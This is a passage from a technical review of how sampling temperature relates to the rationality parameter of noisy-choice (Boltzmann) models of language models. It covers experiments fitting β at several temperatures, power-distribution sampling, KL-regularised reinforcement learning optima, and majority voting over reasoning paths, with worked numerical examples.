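Researchers could test whether β = k/T holds in practice by fitting β at several temperatures. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) came close to doing this in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*. To test a theorem about majority votes among imperfectly rational experts, they needed experts whose rationality they could adjust. They used GPT-4o-mini and varied its temperature, explicitly assuming that its logits are proportional to expected utility.

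Huang and colleagues tested the model on 400 scenarios in which someone picks one of two boxes, which hold red and blue balls in different proportions, and draws a ball. The model has to infer which box the ball came from, and Bayes' rule gives the correct probability for each box. They ran each scenario 20 times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and fitted a logistic curve to how often the model answered "left" at each correct probability. The slope of the curve is their estimate of β, which they write as λ. The estimate was close to infinity at T = 0, 13.25 at T = 0.5 and 8.93 at T = 1.

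They conclude that language models behave as the theory of noisy choice predicts, but the estimate changed in the predicted direction by less than the predicted amount. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 should have doubled the estimate to 17.9, but it rose by only 48%.

The near-infinite estimate at T = 0 suggests that GPT-4o-mini's most likely answer was correct in almost every scenario. A fixed preference for one box probably doesn't explain it, because Huang and colleagues added a left-right mirror image of every observation before fitting, which has the same effect as pooling two orders. With the mirrored data included, a strong preference for "left" would have kept the estimate finite.

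The gap between the logits may instead not be proportional to the gap in expected utility. If it grew with the square of the utility gap, for example, choices between options of similar utility would be unusually close to 50/50, and halving T would multiply the fitted slope by √2, an increase of 41%. Other relationships would also fit the result, and three temperatures are too few to choose among them. But the example shows that a model can rank every pair of options correctly and still not follow the 1/T law.

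In a larger experiment, Helzner had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each do two tasks at five temperatures. In one task the model chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other it chose among gambles on urns that paid between $0 and $3, some with known odds and some without. Each menu had two to four options from a pool of 30. The model saw about 100 menus three times each, with the options in different positions, for a total of about 300 choices at each temperature. Since nobody knows what odds a model assigns to an urn with unknown odds, Helzner estimated its beliefs and utilities together with β.

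The table below shows GPT-4o's results on the urns, using Helzner's utility scale of 0 to 1. The last column applies the 1/T law to the value at T = 1.

| T | Fitted β (median) | 90% interval | Predicted by 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 74 to 167 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 107 | 73 to 164 | 280 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 65 to 155 | 120 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 57 to 126 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 36 to 80 | 56 |

When the expected utilities of two gambles differ by 0.01, GPT-4o would choose the better one 63% of the time with β = 52 and 75% of the time with β = 110.

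β very probably falls as temperature rises. Helzner puts the probability of a downward trend at 98% for the urns and 99% for the insurance claims. From T = 0.7 upwards, the medians are also roughly where the 1/T law would put them. Below that, the estimate almost stops rising, as if the noise from sampling came on top of some other source of error that temperature doesn't touch.

GPT-4o's choices themselves probably kept the estimate of β at T = 0 from going much higher. If GPT-4o had chosen the best gamble every time, the data would have favoured ever larger values of β, and only the prior would have kept the estimate finite. But at every temperature, the data narrowed the uncertainty about β to around a third of what the prior allowed. Greedy decoding adds no sampling noise, so the remaining noise comes from choices that the fitted ranking gets wrong, and position bias is an obvious possible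 cause. Helzner rotated the options because early trials had revealed such a bias, but the fitted model has no term for position. If GPT-4o changes its answer when the options move, the model has to treat the change as noise.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the medians for β on the insurance task were 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. On the urn task they were 85, 56, 82, 53 and 66. Helzner calls both results inconclusive and calculates that the insurance experiment could only have detected a change in β of at least about 36 per unit of temperature, roughly half of Claude's average value. GPT-4o's slope on that task, about 25, would have been too small to detect.

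Temperature may still have a modest effect on Claude, but an effect as strong as the 1/T law does not look possible, at least for the procedure as a whole. Under that law, β should increase fivefold when T falls from 1 to 0.2. On both tasks, the median for β was instead lower at 0.2 than at 1. The prior makes very high values of β unlikely, but it can't explain why the estimate went down.

Helzner also warns that β here describes a whole pipeline. The model wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose among the options based on its assessments. A separate system converted the assessments into numerical features, from which the statistical fit inferred the model's beliefs. Temperature affected both the writing and the choosing. At T = 1.5, GPT-4o may have chosen less reliably, or it may have assessed the gambles less well but applied those assessments as reliably as before. Helzner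 suggests holding the numerical features constant across temperatures as one way to start separating the stages.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and later models have been tested less directly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 play a bluffing game against itself. Each player gets a secret number, claims a number at least as high, and risks a penalty if the other player challenges a false claim. With low secret numbers, Haiku bluffed 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, 65% at 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 55% at 1.0. Each figure comes from ten games and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a real trend.

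Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected the rest of their data at T = 1 and say that their fitted β mixes the language model's preferences with the provider's sampling. They argue that separating the two would take an experiment with token logits. They also found that a much simpler model, which gives each language model a fixed rate of bluffing and ignores the payoffs, predicted new choices at least as well as the Boltzmann model. In the notation used here, kU added no predictive power beyond b, so the fitted β is weak evidence that these language models were responding to payoffs at all.

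Several studies have tested whether temperature changes the bias itself. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how language models choose between travel bookings, identified five models that picked by position almost regardless of price or quality. Four of them still did so at T = 0.7. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, no longer did, but its choices responded only weakly to price. Gemma3 4B, whose choices did depend on the offers, became more sensitive to price in the fitted model at the higher temperature, whereas 1/T scaling predicts that it would become less sensitive. This could happen if a higher temperature reduced the effect of position on choices between closely matched offers, as in the worked example, where the fitted β rises from 0 at T = 0 to 0.62 at T = 1.

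*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined six models that grade texts by choosing a score from a list. Their preference for particular places in the list was about equally strong at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, agreed better with human graders at higher temperatures, with the correlation rising from 0.22 to 0.31 on one dataset, but its bias was no smaller. Averaging several sampled scores recovered fine distinctions that greedy decoding loses. For instance, a grader that gives 4 a probability of 0.55 and 3 a probability of 0.45 always answers 4 at T = 0, just as a grader that is certain of 4 does.

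Changing the temperature can shift average results as well as their spread. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used a language model as a simulated shopper choosing between brands, and found that market shares became more even as the temperature rose above 1. A researcher who changes the temperature only to make answers more or less varied may also change which brand appears popular, and by how much.

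Foster provides the most recent evidence, from November 2026. Higher temperatures made the open-weight models' moves in matching pennies less predictable and pushed them towards an even split. An even split is the equilibrium for the player who wants to match, so raising the temperature makes a model in that role look more rational. In equilibrium, the other player chooses one of the two moves only 25% of the time when the multiple is 4, and 12.5% when it is 8, so the same change makes a model in that role look less rational.

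In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose one letter with a given probability, such as one in three. When the requested probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 31B chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its one-letter answers. Temperature made no visible difference between 0.25 and 1.5. The gap between the two logits must have been around ten or more to produce no exceptions even at 1.5.

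Researchers can't run this kind of test on some newer models. Foster had to use the default temperature for Claude Haiku 5.5 because its provider does not let users change it.

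## Temperature acts on tokens, not on whole answers

A one-letter reply takes a single draw, so only one distribution is rescaled by the temperature. A written solution to a maths problem takes hundreds of draws, and the software rescales each next-token distribution separately. A Boltzmann chooser whose options were complete answers would instead rescale the probability of each whole answer once. The two procedures usually give different results, even with the same starting probabilities and the same exponent.

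### The two formulas

Let p(y) be the probability of a complete answer y at T = 1. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the text before it. At temperature T, the model produces y with probability

p_T(y) = Πₙ [ p(yₙ | y_<n)^(1/T) / Zₙ ], where Zₙ = Σᵥ p(v | y_<n)^(1/T)

Here yₙ is the token at position n, y_<n is the text before it, and v runs over the vocabulary. A chooser over complete answers would produce y with probability

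π_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z, where Z = Σ p(y′)^α over all possible answers y′

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls this the power distribution. It is the Boltzmann rule with log p(y) as the utility and α as the rationality parameter.

If α = 1/T, the two numerators are equal and only the normalising constants differ. The power distribution divides by Z, which is the same for every answer and so cancels when we compare two answers. Temperature sampling divides by the product of all the Zₙ, and each Zₙ depends on the text so far. When T is below 1, Zₙ is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain of the next token, and much smaller where many tokens are plausible. Low temperature therefore gives relatively more probability to answers that pass through uncertain positions than the power distribution does.

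*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens, a and b, and answers two tokens long. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9. After b, a and b each have probability 0.5. The four answers therefore have probabilities 0.54 (aa), 0.06 (ab), 0.20 (ba) and 0.20 (bb).

With α = 2, the power distribution squares these probabilities to get 0.2916, 0.0036, 0.04 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.3752. Answers beginning with b have a total probability of 0.08/0.3752, or 0.213.

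Temperature 1/2 squares the token probabilities instead. For the first token, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so Z₁ is 0.52 and b gets 0.16/0.52, or 0.308. For the second token, Z₂ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 after a, but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 after b. So the squared probability of aa is divided by 0.52 × 0.82 = 0.426, and that of ba by 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.26.

| | aa | ab | ba | bb | Total beginning with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
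| Original probabilities | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.777 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.684 | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.308 |

Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of aa over ab, from 2.20 to 4.39, because the two answers share a first token and so have the same divisor. Noise on whole answers would also double them. But the log-odds of aa over ba rise only from 0.99 to 1.49. An observer who took log p(y) as the utility would estimate β = 2 from aa and ab but β = 1.5 from aa and ba, so no single β fits even this small model.

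Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title, proves that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token answers. Suppose the first token is b 99% of the time and a otherwise, and that b has a million equally likely continuations while a has only one. At temperature 1/2, 99.99% of answers begin with b, but only 1% do under the power distribution with α = 2. Greedy decoding always starts with b, although the one answer that starts with a is about 10,000 times as probable as any other. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) had already pointed out that token-by-token sampling at T → 0 need not find the most probable sequence.

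Lowering the temperature can even make whole answers more varied. For a Boltzmann chooser, raising β always reduces the entropy of its choices, unless all the options are equally good. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a two-token model where this fails. The first token is a 51–49 split. The likelier token leads to another 51–49 split, and the other leads to a 99–1 split. Lowering T from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the entropy of the complete answers from 1.52 to 1.55 bits, because the model more often takes the branch with the uncertain second token. The effect is tiny here, and the paper leaves open how much it matters in real language models.

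### Sampling from the power distribution

Several researchers had argued that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write. If so, sharpening the original model's distribution should bring similar gains without that training. Karan and Du wanted to test this idea.

The obstacle is Z, which sums over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. They take a draft, pick a random position, and have the model rewrite everything from there on at low temperature. They then accept the new version y′ in place of y with probability

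min{ 1, [p(y′)^α × q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α × q(y′ | y)] }

where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ from y. Z cancels in the ratio. After enough repetitions, the drafts follow the power distribution. Karan and Du built each answer in blocks of 192 tokens with ten rewrites per block, which cost about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They used α = 4 and tested three small models on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including a version trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method:

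| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. But most of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from low temperature alone (19.4 of the 25.2 points on MATH500). On GPQA, low temperature and power sampling differed by about seven questions out of 198, which could be chance.

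The programming gains also depend on the test set-up. Karan and Du reported that power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.9% to 62.2% on HumanEval. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured 64.0% for the same model with ordinary sampling and 76.2% with Karan and Du's method, a gain less than half as large.

Later work looked for cheaper samplers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) starts from the power distribution's own rule for the next token v, which gives it a weight of

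p(v | text so far)^α × ζ(v)

where ζ(v) sums the αth powers of the probabilities of all possible continuations after v. In the two-token example, ζ is 0.82 for a and 0.50 for b. Temperature leaves this factor out, so the two methods agree only where ζ is the same for every possible next token. *Scalable Power Sampling* estimates ζ from a few sampled continuations, and reports more than ten times less delay than Metropolis–Hastings.

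Azizi and colleagues instead sample many candidates in parallel at temperature 1/α. At every position, they multiply each candidate's weight by Zₙ, which cancels the division by Zₙ in temperature sampling. From time to time, they drop candidates with low weights and copy those with high ones. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% with this method and 70.6% with Metropolis–Hastings. The method took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis–Hastings took 28 times as long.

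### Doubts about the samplers and the target

Zhou and colleagues argue that Metropolis–Hastings explores slowly because a rewrite from a random position usually changes the details of a solution but not its strategy. They get better scores by rewriting from positions where the model's uncertainty has just jumped.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, find that the samplers do not reach the power distribution on realistic budgets, and that the distribution's exact shape has little to do with the gains. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 candidates, the weight concentrated on about eight within 64 tokens. They also tried a cruder method that generates 16 candidates at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most probable. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and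 63.1% for low temperature alone.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already tuned to follow instructions, improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4%. The untuned version ended up giving very short responses. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so a high α favours short answers regardless of their quality.

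Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had more success with a different training method. At temperature 0.25, their trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.5% on MATH500, up from 70.1%. But on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training only towards the power distribution lowered the score, and they had to add a term that keeps the model close to ordinary low-temperature sampling. The benefit seems to depend on the model, and none of these experiments used a model larger than 14 billion parameters.

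Sharpening can also hurt when an answer is chosen by a vote over several responses. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight responses per problem and weighted each vote to imitate the power distribution with α = 4. This scored lower than an equal vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score on olympiad mathematics fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% scored by a single ordinary response.

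For example, suppose three different solutions, each with probability 0.2, reach the correct answer, and one with probability 0.4 reaches a wrong answer. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.6. With α = 4, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.84, because the power distribution applies the exponent to the probability of each solution, not to the total for each answer.

These results limit the Boltzmann reading of the power distribution, because the "utility" in that reading is a text's log-probability, and probable texts are often but not reliably correct. Raising α makes choices follow log-probability more closely, so it improves accuracy only where more probable texts are more likely to be correct.

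### Training with a reward and a KL penalty

A Boltzmann distribution over whole responses does appear in the theory of reinforcement learning. A reward function r(y) scores each complete response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses from the model in training, π. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

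J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β_KL Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all responses. Papers usually write the coefficient as plain β. The subscript here distinguishes it from the rationality parameter, which it resembles only upside down.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation, as in *Learning When to Think* (2026), adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

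r(y) − β_KL (log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β_KL + a constant, so the optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β_KL) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y′) exp(r(y′)/β_KL)

*EXACT* (2026) adds that this maximum is unique because J is strictly concave. Each prompt has one Z, since the objective concerns the probabilities of complete responses. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same formula to control theory in the 2000s and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

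The log-odds between two responses at the optimum are

log [π*(y)/π*(y′)] = log [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)]/β_KL

The reference model acts here like the fixed bias b in a one-token choice. Suppose response A earns a reward of 1 and response B earns 0, and the reference model writes A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time. With β_KL = 0.5, the optimal model writes A only 7% of the time. A plain Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 would pick A 88% of the time. Anyone who fitted the plain rule to this model's responses would conclude that it prefers B, even though its training rewarded A.

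β_KL therefore sets how much reward justifies a given departure from a particular reference model, not how rational the finished model is. Developers choose it before training, and like the rationality parameter, it has meaning only relative to the units of reward. A user can't adjust it afterwards by rescaling the probabilities of whole responses, because that would sharpen the reference model's distribution as well as the effect of the reward.

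The two kinds of sharpening coincide in one special case. Talwar and colleagues show that if the reward is β_KL(α − 1) log π_ref(y), the optimum is exactly the power distribution of the reference model, and they used this result to train towards that distribution.

Real training only approximates π*. The formula gives the best of all possible distributions, but training can reach only those that one network can represent, as the set-up in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit. The network must also produce the distribution token by token, so every next-token probability must account for all possible continuations. The model learns by sampling some responses, receiving their rewards and making small updates. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, no algorithm computes the optimum by listing every response.

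Sampling misses rare responses. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent response a probability of one in a trillion, and its reward is 1 higher than that of any other response. With β_KL = 0.02, the formula multiplies its odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the optimal model would write almost nothing else. A training run that samples a million responses will almost certainly never sample it. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base, the model also learned nothing from 39% of the groups of sampled answers, because every answer in the group received the same reward.

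A model can also score close to the maximum of J and still be far from π*. Substituting the formula for π* into J shows that the shortfall equals β_KL times the KL divergence from π to π*. With β_KL = 0.01, a model that falls short by only 0.05 units of reward has a divergence of 5, so its typical responses are about 150 times more probable under π than under π*. If β_KL is set to zero, as some developers do, any model that writes only top-scoring responses is optimal, and the theory no longer predicts a Boltzmann distribution.

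## Answers of reasoning models as mixtures over reasoning paths

Many different texts can end in the same answer, and people who put a question to a reasoning model mostly care about the answer. To find the probability of an answer, we have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it:

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Here q is the question, a is an answer and r is a reasoning path, which is everything the model writes before its answer. P(r | q) is the probability that the model writes r, and P(a | q, r) is the probability that it then answers a. The sum runs over every path the model could write. There are far too many paths to list, so researchers sample some and count how often each answer comes up. Statisticians call a distribution with this structure a mixture.

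A model's answers can vary because it writes different reasoning paths on different attempts, or because it answers differently after the same path. Most of the variation seems to come from the path. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had Qwen2.5-7B write 64 solutions to each question in GPQA Diamond, and measured the gap in log-probability between the letter it gave and the most likely other letter. Even when a solution's answer differed from the model's most common answer to that question, the median gap was at least 20.4, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. At a temperature of 2, a gap of that size would still leave odds of about 27,000 to one, so temperature has almost no effect at the answer token and changes the answer by changing the path.

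The logits at a reasoning model's answer token are therefore a poor guide to its answer distribution, since they describe P(a | q, r) for only one reasoning path. A researcher who inferred preferences from these logits would find almost no noise, even if the model gave a different answer on half of its attempts. Bahuguna inferred that the variation comes from the reasoning path but did not measure this directly, and the result comes from one small model.

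Near-certainty at the answer token is not very surprising, because a solution usually states its conclusion before it gives the letter. But the answer often stops changing much earlier. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) interrupted three models after every reasoning step and made them answer immediately. The uncertainty of these early answers dropped abruptly about 30–34% of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones.

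In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated hundreds of new continuations from each point along one reasoning path, let each continuation run to a final answer, and counted the answers. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced this method. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the answer distribution barely changed for long stretches and then shifted sharply at a few forking points, sometimes after a single token.

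### A ranking that flips with temperature

In the previous section's example, a model can write four solutions to a problem. One has probability 0.4 and gives the answer 12. The other three have probability 0.2 each and give the correct answer, 18. Suppose the four paths separate at a single token, after which the rest of each path is nearly certain.

At T = 1, the model answers 18 on 60% of attempts. At T = 0.5, the software squares the four probabilities at the branching token and rescales them. The path to 12 gets 0.16/0.28, or 57%, and the three paths to 18 share the other 43%. Greedy decoding always takes the path to 12. At any temperature above zero, the log-odds are

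log [P(18) / P(12)] = log 3 − (log 2)/T

because three paths lead to 18, and each is half as probable as the path to 12.

| T | Share of answers that are 18 | Log-odds of 18 over 12 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 0.75 | 18 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 18 |
| 0.63 | 50% | 0 | tie |
| 0.5 | 43% | −0.29 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 16% | −1.67 | 12 |
| 0 | 0% | minus infinity | 12 |

A researcher who fitted utilities to this model's answers would conclude that it prefers 18 at T = 1 and 12 at T = 0.5. Fixed utilities with noise scaled by T can't produce both results, because they make the log-odds a constant divided by T, so changing the temperature can change the size of the log-odds but not their sign. Adding a bonus for position or wording doesn't help, because the bonus is also divided by T. The sign changes here because the model's log-odds include a log 3 term, which comes from the number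 of paths and doesn't depend on temperature.

In this example, the Boltzmann rule holds for the choice among the four paths, with each path's log-probability as its utility, but it fails once we group the paths by answer. Similarly, in statistical physics, a system at high temperature can be more likely to have high energy than low energy if it has many more high-energy states.

For this reason, *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines a model's majority answer separately for each temperature. A model therefore has no single answer distribution to fit a utility to unless the temperature is fixed.

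### Voting over paths

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned the mixture formula into a method for answering questions called self-consistency, which samples several reasoning paths and returns the most common final answer. They expected correct solutions to agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do, since there are many ways to go wrong.

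One of their examples asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled paths reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other calculated that the second stop was at mile 45, then subtracted 20.

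On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, PaLM scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 paths sampled at T = 0.7. So the vote and the greedy answer must have differed on at least 17.9% of the questions. A Boltzmann chooser's most common answer would be the same at both temperatures, and 40 samples would usually be enough to find it. PaLM dates from 2022, and the two answers can differ on far fewer questions when a model already gets nearly all of them right.

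Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole text, but this scored 59.9% and lost most of the gain. A more probable text already appears more often in the sample, so this weighting counts its probability twice, much as the power distribution with α = 2 does.

A vote estimates which answer has the highest P(a | q) at the sampling temperature. In the example with 12 and 18, where 18 is correct, a vote over nine samples at T = 1 returns 18 about 73% of the time, and a vote over 65 samples returns it 95% of the time. At T = 0.5, the wrong answer is the most probable one, and a vote over 65 samples returns 12 about 88% of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the general result that a vote's error falls exponentially with the number of samples if the correct answer is the most probable, but extra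 samples make the error more likely if a wrong answer is the most probable.

On hard questions, the most probable answer is often wrong. Using 64 samples per question, Bahuguna found that voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because the gains on questions where voting helped outweighed the losses on the others.

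Neither of those models was trained for long reasoning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, using five benchmarks and eight answers per problem. In all ten comparisons, turning reasoning on made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Wang, Wei and colleagues' idea that errors scatter is therefore less true of models that reason.

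However, reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%, and these are the problems where the result of a vote depends on whether the wrong answers agree. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on MATH-500 a vote over eight answers closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for models both with and without reasoning.

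Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting each path's vote by the model's confidence, on eight model configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. In the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, higher answer-token probability was even associated with wrong answers. Xu and colleagues report a small but consistent gain from giving more weight to paths whose uncertainty dropped clearly during the reasoning, a signal that Althoubi did not test. Information about how a path developed may therefore be useful for weighting votes even if confidence at its last token is not.

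### Sharpening the answers instead of the texts

Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers and hard for computer programs, since two programs can do the same thing without sharing a line. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, propose a softer alternative. They apply an exponent to the total probability of each answer:

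P_α(a | q) = P(a | q)^α / Σ P(a′ | q)^α

where the sum runs over all possible answers a′. With α = 4, the correct answer in the running example rises from 60% to 84%. Under the power distribution, which sharpens whole texts, it falls to 16%.

In this formula, α acts as a rationality parameter for final answers, with log P(a | q) as the utility. Doubling α doubles the log-odds between any two answers, an effect temperature does not have. As α grows, the distribution approaches the result of a vote over unlimited samples. As with the power distribution, a higher α helps only where the most probable option is correct.

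To sample from this distribution, Arzhantsev and colleagues use the fact that when α is a whole number K,

P(a | q)^K = the average of P(a | q, r₁) × … × P(a | q, r_K)

over sets of K independently sampled paths. Their algorithm writes K paths in parallel and then a single answer that follows all of them. For each token of the answer, it multiplies the token's probabilities after each of the K paths, rescales the products so that they add up to 1, and draws from the result. This is an approximation, because it ignores how probable the rest of the answer would be after each token. If each path makes the model nearly certain of its answer, as in Bahuguna's measurements, the products will favour whichever answer most of the K paths support. The algorithm then behaves much like a vote that needs no rule for matching answers.

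These are the results for Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and two programming benchmarks:

| | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 70.9% | 84.3% | 26.6% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 69.4% | 89.0% | 30.3% |
| Majority vote, 32 paths | 84.8% | 88.4% | 27.4% |
| Marginal sharpening, 32 paths | 84.0% | 92.7% | 30.3% |

Marginal sharpening nearly matched voting on mathematics and beat it on programming, where exact matches between answers are rare. Its lead over voting on HumanEval+ was about seven problems out of 164. It took 3 minutes per problem on that benchmark, compared with 115 for power sampling. It also beat voting on both programming benchmarks with the 8-billion-parameter model. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it beat voting on LiveCodeBench and tied on HumanEval+.

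Part of the gain over ordinary sampling probably comes from having more chances to finish within the length limit, rather than from sharpening. Arzhantsev and colleagues cut off each response at 8,192 tokens, and halving that limit reduced the accuracy of ordinary sampling on MATH-500 from 70.9% to 45.1%. Many single attempts evidently reached the limit before giving an answer, while a method that generates 32 paths will usually have some that finished.

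### Following the answer distribution along a path

A vote uses only complete paths. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, track how the answer distribution changes while the model is still writing. If c₁ to c_k are the first k tokens of a path, they define

p_k(a) = P(a | q, c₁, …, c_k)

which averages over all the ways the model might continue. Before the model writes anything, this is just P(a | q). In the running example, p₀ gives 18 a probability of 60%, and the branching token moves that to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. At every point, the current distribution is the average of the distributions that could follow, weighted by the probability of each next token. So a path can move towards an answer only if other possible paths move away from it.

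They applied this to sixteen open-weight models with between 1.5 and 34 billion parameters, on two sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), algebra problems from MATH and the ARC science questions. For each question they sampled one path at T = 0.7. They generated 16 new continuations from checkpoints every 16 tokens along the path and recorded the answers. A path of 240 tokens has 16 checkpoints, counting the start and the end, so it needs 256 continuations.

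An answer leads at a checkpoint if it is the most common among the continuations or tied for most common. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sort paths into eight types by when the correct answer leads and whether the model's original answer was correct.

| Original answer | Type | When the correct answer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stable success | Throughout |
| Right | Rescue | At the end but not at the start |
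| Right | Detour success | At the start and the end, with a gap in between |
| Right | Fragile success | Not at the end |
| Wrong | Never discovered | At no checkpoint |
| Wrong | Escape | At the start but not at the end |
| Wrong | Failed rescue | Only somewhere in between |
| Wrong | Stochastic miss | At the end |

For a noise model, the most important contrast is between a stochastic miss and an answer the model never discovered. In a stochastic miss, the original attempt gave a wrong answer, but most continuations from the last checkpoint, perhaps 11 of 16, give the right one. The Boltzmann rule describes this kind of error, in which the right answer is the most probable but the model happens to sample another. Sampling several more answers from the same point and taking a vote would probably correct it.

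When the correct answer is never discovered, some wrong answer is ahead at every checkpoint, including the one before the model writes anything. A vote over fresh attempts would probably also return a wrong answer, and would do so more reliably with more attempts. A benchmark scores both cases as one wrong answer, so fitting β to the scores treats them as the same amount of noise.

The labels are less clear-cut than their names suggest. "Never discovered" means that the correct answer never led, though it may have appeared, and 16 continuations are too few to measure a lead reliably. If there are only two possible answers and the correct one has a steady probability of 25%, it will lead or tie about 3% of the time at any one checkpoint, and has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once over 16 checkpoints. Some paths that belong under "never discovered" will therefore get another label.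 Stochastic misses should be rare wherever the completed reasoning nearly fixes the answer, as it did in Bahuguna's experiment. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues cut off paths at 600 tokens, which may have left more of them undecided.

Models with similar accuracy often had quite different mixes of the eight types, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell how a model fails. Uncertainty isn't enough either, because paths with similar uncertainty throughout often differed in which answer was most probable. For example, a model that gives the answer 12 a probability of 90% and the answer 18 a probability of 10% is exactly as uncertain as one with those probabilities reversed. Paths varied more within a single combination of model and benchmark than between models or between benchmarks.

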